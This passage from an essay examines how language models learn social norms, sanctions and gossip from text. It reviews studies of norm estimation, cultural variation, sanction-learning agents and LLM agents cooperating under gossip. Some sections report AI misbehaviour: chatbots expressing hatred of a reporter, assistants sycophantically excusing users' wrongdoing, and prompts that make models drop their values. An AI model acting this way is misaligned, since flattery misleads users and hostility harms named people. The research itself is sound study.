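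The comparison favours the models, because participants gave their own opinions while the models tried to estimate the average. Strimling and colleagues argue that people who rate appropriateness are also estimating a shared standard. The follow-up *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* addressed the objection more directly by having 320 people estimate averages too. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. But people's errors differed, so averaging their estimates made them much more accurate, while averaging the models' estimates hardly helped. Combining people's and models' estimates worked best, so the people must have known things the models didn't.

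The models tended to make the same mistakes. In the 2025 study, all four overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and books often depict romance in cinemas but rarely describe the people sitting behind the couple. Three of the four models greatly underestimated how acceptable people find reading in church, perhaps because the models treated it as private reading while participants thought of hymns and prayers. Another possible reason is that people are more likely to write about someone caught with a novel during the sermon than about someone reading a hymn.

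The models probably didn't succeed by memorising survey results. GPT-4.5's estimate of the rating for waving to a friend in one's own room was off by 4.7 points out of 9, an error it could have avoided if it had memorised the published figure.

### Predicting what others will do about it

Knowing that people disapprove of an act is different from knowing what they will do about it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge of what people will do by asking 871 Americans and six models how various observers would respond to 450 norm violations from Reddit. The human participants expected the response to depend on how close the observer was to the offender.

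| Observer | Would do nothing | Would confront the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Close friends and family | 22% | 35% |
| Colleagues, acquaintances and distant friends | 38% | 12.5% |
| Strangers | 60% | 8% |

The models predicted more punishment than people did, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. The three open models overestimated acquaintances' gossip by up to 66%. Some models predicted that strangers would hold back more, but the models still agreed with people least about strangers. When Rai and colleagues asked what observers *should* do, the models' answers shifted from gossip to confrontation. People expected gossip but did not think it right, and they still often preferred to do nothing. They also expected some close friends and relatives to feel shame or guilt about the offence themselves, which the models mostly failed to predict.

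We would expect this kind of bias in a model that learned from recorded reactions. As with the thieving treasurers in the newspapers, people are more likely to write about a case that drew a reaction, so a model that predicted their texts perfectly would still overestimate how often strangers react.

Rai and colleagues mention this explanation, but also suggest that post-training may reward decisive answers and open condemnation. They could not separate the two explanations because they tested only post-trained models. Their comparison also uses people's expectations rather than observed behaviour. They point out that people may overestimate how often others punish. If so, the models are even further from the truth.

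### Base models, assistants and what is in front of them

The same difficulty affects the tests of verdicts and ratings, because all of them used assistants. Strimling and colleagues conclude that models can learn norms statistically from language alone. But a low rating for a rude answer during post-training is a kind of sanction, so some of an assistant's knowledge of norms could come from post-training. Post-training could also hide knowledge, for example by making an assistant less likely to predict a cruel reply.

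Researchers could test a base model more directly by giving it a new post from the forum, stopping just before the first verdict, and comparing the probability it assigns to each possible verdict with the verdicts readers gave. This would test next-word prediction itself, without requiring the model to follow instructions.

A model can also pick up a norm from the text it is given, without having learned it in training. Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, placed six assistants in simulated group chats. Another language model played the other members, who followed a hidden norm and showed disapproval when the assistant broke it. In one chat, members met bad news with dark jokes and found sympathy awkward. Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or changed its behaviour within three turns of a sanction 84% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80%, and the four open models between 58% and 72%. Direct rebukes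 produced a correction more often than mocking imitation did (80% against 61%), so an assistant would be more likely to miss the kind of teasing remark with which the Ju/'hoansi often began.

An apology is weak evidence that an assistant has worked out the norm, since assistants apologise readily. Jacniacki and Bilski therefore also checked whether assistants that had seen more examples of the norm before their first mistake made fewer mistakes afterwards. Claude and Gemini did, but the open models did not. The examples may not be the reason, though, because an assistant that sees many of them before its first mistake has usually gone longer without making one, perhaps because that norm was easy for it. Habits from training also persisted. Assistants complied 99% of the time when the group preferred informal forms of address, but only 64% when it preferred formal ones.

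### Changing the training text

To show that a model learned something from a particular kind of text, researchers have to change the text and retrain the model. Li and colleagues did this with Olmo-1B, a small open model. They kept the amount of text from C4, a cleaned web corpus, constant and added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the mixture. They trained two models on each mixture to reduce the influence of chance.

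Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic language. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless text using only a model's internal activity. Classifiers for the model trained on 25% 4chan text were slightly but reliably more accurate than those for the model trained on none. This is the clearest evidence here that a base model's ability to recognise objectionable text depends on its training data.

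The same models also wrote more toxic text. With 10% 4chan text in the training data, the average toxicity of one set of outputs rose from 41 to 50 out of 100. But when Li and colleagues told the models to be respectful, the model trained with 4chan text scored 29, while the one trained without it scored 32. The model trained with 4chan text also responded much more strongly when they altered its internal activity to suppress toxicity.

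Recognising abuse is only a small part of knowing what a community punishes, and 4chan is an odd place to learn it, since users there can be abusive with few consequences. The classifiers relied on texts that people had already labelled as toxic or harmless. The models had learned to separate the two kinds of text, but the judgement that one was bad came from the people who labelled them. Li and colleagues also added the 4chan text without removing anything, so the models trained with it had more training text overall. The researchers did not train another set of models with an equal amount of ordinary forum talk added, so some of the gain could come from extra variety.

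Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Longpre and others in which filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering most kinds of questions. Myntti and colleagues trained small models on single categories of text and found that narrative text helped with questions about social situations. None of these experiments measured what models know about sanctions. A more direct test would replace all the forum and news text in a corpus with the same amount of other writing, then measure how well a base model trained on that corpus predicts appropriateness ratings and observers' reactions.

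### Whose norms a model learns

The successful predictions of appropriateness were of Americans' judgments. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared the estimates of four recent models with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey covered 150 scenarios, such as singing or arguing in various places.

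All four models made societies look too similar. On average, the differences between societies in their estimates were less than half as large as in the survey. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given scenario, with correlations that averaged between 0.23 and 0.33. Within a single society, the models spread their ratings more widely than people did, so the small differences between societies were not due to a general avoidance of extreme numbers.

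Accuracy varied widely by behaviour. For GPT-5, the average correlation was 0.62 for kissing but only 0.07 for talking and 0.11 for reading a newspaper. The models did best on behaviour that people object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may discuss such differences more openly in text, though they call this provisional because the survey covered only 15 kinds of behaviour. If they are right, models learn more about norms that people argue over than about norms that everyone takes for granted.

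When the researchers named no society, the models' estimates were usually closest to the ones they gave for the United States. But they were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest out of 90 societies. A user who doesn't mention a country may therefore get a model's inexact estimate of American norms.

Models trained to predict the next word may understate the differences between societies. Forum users seldom say where they live, so a model often can't connect a reaction with a society, and a great deal of English text comes from Americans. When Eriksson and colleagues used the local language for 16 societies, the estimates became somewhat more accurate, but the differences between societies were still too small. None of the models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic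 questionnaire.

About 70% of the survey's participants were students, and the samples were not representative. Eriksson and colleagues found that asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy, so the choice of participants probably doesn't explain most of the errors. The researchers can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or have it but fail to use it when asked for a number.

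### Acts without reactions

In the earlier example, Ines became less sure that the street had a rule when she heard only that Karl had taken three portions. A model faces a similar problem on a larger scale. Suppose that 100 pages in a corpus mention a guest taking extra food and that 20 of them go on to mention an objection. A model that predicts these pages well has learned how often writers record objections, so it will expect one time in five, even if guests at real suppers object three times in five.

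For serious offences this does little harm. A reporter doesn't need to add that people disapproved of a stabbing, because words like "attack" and "victim" already convey it, and plenty of other text discusses why stabbing is wrong. Ruth's description can also carry a judgement. If she writes that Karl "grabbed" three portions, a model can learn from that word even if nobody replies, whereas "had" would give it almost nothing to learn from. The risk is greatest for minor or local norms that people enforce with a look or by not inviting someone again. The street's rule about portions might appear in only one thread, and if the filters remove the replies, the thread will read like an account of normal behaviour.

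*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes stories that could help measure how much a model relies on recorded disapproval to recognise a broken norm. In some versions a bystander scolds the character who breaks the norm, and in others nobody reacts. In one, a bystander also punishes the people who failed to object. If a model recognised the breach only when someone scolded the character, it would be relying on the reaction in the story. To find out what a model can learn from reactions in its training data, researchers could invent a norm, write many threads in which people break it, and train one copy of a model on the full threads and another on the same threads without the replies. Because the norm would be new, neither copy could have learned it elsewhere.

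### The reputations of real people

A model can also learn about named people. When it learns a norm, it can draw on thousands of separate incidents, so one false accusation makes little difference. But it may learn about a person from a single episode that many writers have repeated. Removing duplicate pages doesn't solve this, because writers often retell the episode in different words.

*AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) discusses the case of Kevin Roose, a technology reporter for The New York Times. In 2023 he published an account of an unsettling conversation with Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, and many other publications discussed it. Friends and readers kept sending him screenshots of chatbots that seemed unusually hostile to him. Some of these chatbots ran on models unconnected to Bing. When asked how it felt about Roose, one of them accused him at length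 of manipulating Sydney and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose".

The likely explanation is that the later models had trained on articles about the conversation. If so, Roose would have lost standing, without any confrontation, among systems that had never dealt with him. But the case doesn't show how often this happened, because people had little reason to send him screenshots of polite answers. A chatbot that searches the web could also have found the articles while answering, without having learned about him in training.

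The hostility is also different from the disapproval in Ruth's thread. A model that had read about Roose, a reporter, and an angry chatbot might have continued that story when asked how a chatbot feels about him, without having learned that people thought badly of him. In that case, someone who read the answer as a summary of Roose's reputation would be mistaken about where it came from.

Private people such as Karl are probably safer from this, since one thread about him would have little influence on a model. But a model may confuse him with another Karl, and he can't object to a description he never sees. If Ines hears a false story, Ruth can correct it the next day. A correction reaches a trained model only if developers retrain it or give it the new text.

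Models may also change stories when they pass them on. Researchers study this in people with *transmission chains*, in which each participant retells the previous participant's version, as in the game of telephone. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), a paper on communication between AI systems, cites an early experiment of this kind with language models by Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield. According to the title of their 2023 paper, the models showed "human-like content biases". In people, these include a preference for social and negative information. A model asked to summarise Ruth's thread might keep Karl's greed but drop the reader who thought he might just have been hungry. If that summary then ends up on the web, the next corpus will contain a harsher account of the supper than the one people wrote.

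## Whether a model that predicts disapproval is restrained by it

When Ines hears how people talk about Karl, she learns that the street has a rule about portions and that people could talk about her the same way. A language model trained on Ruth's thread may learn the rule as well as Ines does, since models can predict very accurately what people find appropriate. But nobody can punish a model by leaving it off next month's list, and pretraining penalises it only for poor predictions. The model might therefore predict what people punish without this changing how it behaves.

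A model's behaviour starts to matter when people use it as an assistant or agent, because it may then give users advice, send emails or place orders.

### What the prediction loss leaves out

Suppose that, partway through training, a model gives a probability of 0.2 to the words reporting that Karl took three portions and 0.3 to the complaint that follows. Its loss on the two together is

−log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.3 ≈ 2.32 + 1.74 = 4.06 bits.

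Training on the thread reduces this total by raising both probabilities. If they double, to 0.4 and 0.6, the loss falls by two bits, one for the act and one for the complaint. The model is now better at predicting that people will complain about a guest who takes three portions, but it is also more likely to write that a guest takes three. The complaint doesn't count against the act, because the loss just adds the two terms.

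A model can learn restraint from stories that show how people act after hearing complaints. If characters who hear complaints about people taking extra portions usually take only one, the model will predict those stories better by making extra portions less likely. But it is then copying the characters' behavior, and the disapproval itself does not restrain it.

### Restraint by imitation

Copying might be enough to restrain a model. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, propose that people make most decisions by completing patterns, much as a language model completes text. In their theory, Ines at the pot acts as if she had answered three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what a person like her does in a situation like this. Her memories and what she sees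 shape the answers, and she acts on the last one without adding up rewards and penalties.

They give the example of putting a hand in a fire. The idea doesn't usually occur to people, because what they know about fire has already shaped what they are inclined to do. They don't have to remember that fire burns and decide against it. Repeated disapproval could work the same way, so that a well-brought-up guest takes one portion without thinking about what the neighbours would say.

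Leibo and colleagues also define what it means for someone to be sensitive to a sanction. Let m be Ines's memory, which includes Karl taking three portions, and let m′ be the same memory with Ruth's complaint added. Ines is sensitive to the complaint if

P(she takes three | m′) < P(she takes three | m).

The definition doesn't require anyone to have complained about Ines, and it doesn't mention fear. Leibo and colleagues say that people can learn a norm by hearing through gossip that others were sanctioned. They conjecture that if newcomers can tell which remarks are sanctions and make predictions much as the group does, they will adopt the group's norms this way. This is a theory, not an experimental result, and it is mainly about people.

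Much text comes from people whom sanctions have taught to hold back, so a language model that imitates them might hold back too, even though it faces no sanctions itself. Leibo and colleagues discuss a cleaning robot that AI safety researchers described in 2016. The robot was supposed to throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and the researchers thought it would be hard to write a reward that captured such common sense. A language model can already predict that somebody probably wants the phone, and a user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

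I see no reason to doubt that a model can acquire some restraint this way, but I expect it to be patchy for at least three reasons.

A language model imitates what people wrote down, and writers are far more likely to mention guests who take extra than guests who take one portion. A model that imitated the average guest in those accounts would therefore take extra more often than real guests do.

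People's restraint often depends on who is watching. If Karl takes one portion in company and three when he is alone in the kitchen, a model that imitates him faithfully will do the same, because it will have learned his caution about getting caught as well as his manners.

The third reason is that the answer to "what does a person like me do?" depends on which person the model is imitating. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that users can often get a model to drop its values just by asking, and that a prompt can make it act like a righteous person or a psychopath. They think such failures look more like an actor forgetting which part to play than like the pursuit of a hidden goal. That may be a better description, but it's not very reassuring if strangers can change which person the model imitates.

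Their own argument against reward-based theories has a similar implication. They point out that a sufficiently capable predictor can do whatever a reward-maximiser would, because someone can tell it that the goal is to maximise some quantity and ask it what happens next. If so, the same network can act as a considerate guest or a calculating one, and prediction alone doesn't favour either.

### Giving agents a reason to care

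Several of the same researchers had earlier built agents for which other agents' disapproval had consequences. The agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) learned by trial and error in simple video games and were not language models. Each could zap others nearby with a beam. The first zap froze the target for 25 time steps. A second soon afterwards took away 10 points and removed the target from the game for another 25 steps.

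In one game, agents ate berries of three colours, and each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered. So everyone did better if the group planted mostly one colour. But half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. An agent's own colour showed what it had last planted, or turned grey if it had recently been eating, so others could see who was freeloading.

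Every agent received a record of all the occasions on which one agent could have zapped another, including what the potential zapper saw and whether it fired. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this record to gossip that quickly spreads news of who transgressed. Each agent used it to train a classifier, a small network that estimates the probability Ψ that the group would disapprove of what it sees. If z is 1 when the agent fired and 0 when it didn't, the loss on one occasion is

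−z log Ψ − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ).

This is the same kind of loss as in pretraining, except that there are two possible outcomes instead of many thousands of tokens. On its own, it would produce an agent that predicts disapproval and does nothing about it. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore added a second ingredient to the agent's reward:

- a bonus of α for zapping someone when Ψ was at least 0.5
- a penalty of β for zapping someone when Ψ was below 0.5
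- nothing for holding fire.

In most experiments, β was twice α. The bonus rewarded agents for punishing as the group would, not for obeying the norm themselves. They learned to obey because other agents actually zapped them when they didn't.

Over 20 runs of the berry game, agents with the classifier and the extra reward planted a single colour on more than half of the field on average. They also earned more reward than ordinary agents, even after subtracting the reward lost to zapping. They did better in a second game too, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the second game, so the gain must have come from whom they zapped and when.

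The norms were not always good. In some runs, the group settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because a few agents had happened to plant blue early on and the others learned to punish anything else. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifier keep learning throughout training, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. They suggest that once agents stop committing an offence, the classifier gets no more examples of it and may stop predicting disapproval for it. Freezing the classifier partway through training avoided the problem.

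Agents that learned from the full public record of sanctions did best. Those that learned only from sanctions they had witnessed did worse, but still better than agents without a classifier. This is consistent with the models in which gossip sustains cooperation by keeping people's opinions aligned.

These agents got a bonus for taking the group's side and suffered real losses when the group turned on them, and pretraining gives a language model neither. The experiment doesn't show that both are necessary for restraint, but it suggests looking for restraint in a language model in whatever happens to it after pretraining.

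### Assistants that excuse their users

After pretraining, developers penalise a model's own behaviour by making answers that get low ratings less likely. Whether this brings an assistant closer to the norms it has learned depends on what the raters reward.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 4,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. The study used the verdict in the top comment as the readers' view, and selected the posts so that this verdict blamed the poster in exactly half of them. On average, the assistants cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where readers had assigned blame, with rates for individual assistants ranging from 18% to 65%.

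In one post, someone who found no bins in a park left their rubbish bags hanging on a branch. A reader replied that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o said the poster was not at fault and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

The 42% doesn't by itself establish that the assistants knew the norm and ignored it. An assistant that had no idea what readers object to, and cleared 42% of all authors at random, would get the same score. To tell leniency from ignorance, we also need to know how often each assistant cleared the authors whom readers had cleared. If it did so 95% of the time, it could tell the two kinds of post apart and was just reluctant to blame anyone. The best test would ask a model both what the forum will say about a post and who the model itself thinks was wrong. If it predicted blame but excused the author, that would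 show it knew the norm and didn't apply it.

The assistants showed other signs of leniency when Cheng and colleagues gave them 3,027 requests for personal advice and compared their replies with people's. They offered emotional reassurance in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60%. GPT-4o classified the replies, but its labels agreed well with those of three human annotators. Cheng and colleagues describe this behavior as protecting the user's *face*, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person tries to maintain in company.

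Seen this way, an assistant that excuses its user is withholding a direct sanction. People often do the same, but they can still complain to somebody else. An assistant has nobody else to tell, so if it avoids confrontation, the user hears no disapproval at all. Leibo and colleagues worry about this with AI companions. If a user tests one with an extremist joke and it doesn't object, the user may learn that people tolerate such jokes, and if it joins in, the user may conclude that people approve of them.

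### Is post-training to blame?

Developers commonly collect pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and train the assistant to produce the preferred kind. Cheng and colleagues found that datasets of these preferences, too, rewarded answers that protect the user's face.

A modest preference in the ratings used for post-training could outweigh what a model has learned. Suppose a base model, continuing a forum thread, would blame the author with probability 0.7 and excuse them with probability 0.3. One common kind of post-training maximises ratings minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If an excuse is rated d higher than blame, and k is the strength of the penalty, the best solution multiplies the odds of an excuse by e^(d/k). With d/k = 1.5, the odds rise from 0.43 to about 1.9, so the assistant excuses the author about 66% of the time.

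The result still depends on what the base model learned from the forum. If the base model had been 95% likely to blame the author, the same preference would have raised the chance of an excuse only from 5% to about 19%. So we would expect an assistant trained this way to excuse people mainly in doubtful cases and still condemn obvious wrongs.

The datasets reward excuses, but this doesn't prove that post-training caused the assistants' leniency. Advice on the web may be kinder than the verdicts on a forum that exists to pass judgement, so an assistant could have learned some of its leniency in pretraining. Comparing each assistant with its base model on the same posts would help separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. The assistants tested were released in 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may be stricter.

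If raters' preferences are the cause, better instructions to raters might be part of the solution. Leibo and colleagues point out that raters need not act like voters expressing their own tastes. A developer can treat them more like a jury and have them apply a written standard, such as whether the answer plainly tells the user that they were in the wrong. But Cheng and colleagues found that some kinds of face-saving were hard to remove by changing the prompt or by further training, so new instructions to raters may not be enough.

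Public disapproval can also reach a model through its developer. Cheng and colleagues mention that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 after people complained that it flattered them. OpenAI, unlike the model, had reason to fear these complaints.

Leibo and colleagues want to shorten this route by letting assistants learn continually from the communities that use them. An assistant on a forum could learn from members' rebukes of it and of each other, and from records of why moderators banned people. But it might then adopt the norms of whoever sanctioned it most persistently. Leibo and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay, which a group of users deliberately taught to talk offensively, and recommend testing newly learned norms before they take effect.

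### Agents that read gossip as they play

Zhu and colleagues also had language models play the donation game. They told each agent to look after its own long-term interests. After every donation or refusal, the recipient could send the whole group a message about the donor, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The agents could see these messages when they made their next decisions.

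The table gives the share of decisions in which donors helped when the game had no fixed end.

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
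| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |

Gossip made a very large difference to every model. The ranking of the models is less certain, because Zhu and colleagues ran each version only five times. The standard errors for Gemini and Qwen with gossip are more than 20 percentage points, probably because some groups cooperated almost throughout and others hardly at all. The games were also short, although the rules set no fixed end. The reported scores imply that each agent made only four decisions as a donor.

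When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even when gossip was possible, as the theory predicts for selfish players. Some chat models kept helping in these games, which Zhu and colleagues regard as a mistake. The reasoning models also tended to help less when Zhu and colleagues reduced the value of future payoffs.

GPT-4o Mini helped in 36% of decisions without gossip, even though it had nothing to gain and its instructions told it to be selfish. This might be a trace of the inherited restraint that Leibo's theory would lead us to expect, if the model was imitating people who help out of habit. Or perhaps it just failed to work out its best strategy. Six of the eight models never helped without gossip, so if they had inherited any habit of generosity, an instruction to pursue self-interest was enough to override it. This isn't quite a fair test of inherited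 restraint, because a decent person told to play a game selfishly might also refuse to help.

The agents used gossip fairly sensibly. When Zhu and colleagues added a player who never helped and never gossiped, the others helped it less and less as bad reports accumulated. When they added two players who refused to help, praised each other and slandered everyone else, the honest agents still earned more than the liars under most of the models. Reasoning models usually criticised players who refused to help, while chat models mostly described the refusal in neutral terms. The reasoning models' messages were therefore more informative for an audience that needs to know what the group will punish.

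The models got the gossip about Karl from the prompt, so these results don't show that they had absorbed anyone's reputation from a corpus. The prompt also included an instruction to care about future payoffs, which gave them a reason to avoid a reputation like Karl's. Without that instruction, an agent that had read every message might have had no reason to help anybody.

Training still mattered, because the agents had to understand the messages. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply if the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. Several models still cooperated less than with full messages even after the researchers told them that 1 was good and 0 was bad. The agents didn't need to be told that calling a player selfish was a criticism, presumably because they had learned it from text like Ruth's.
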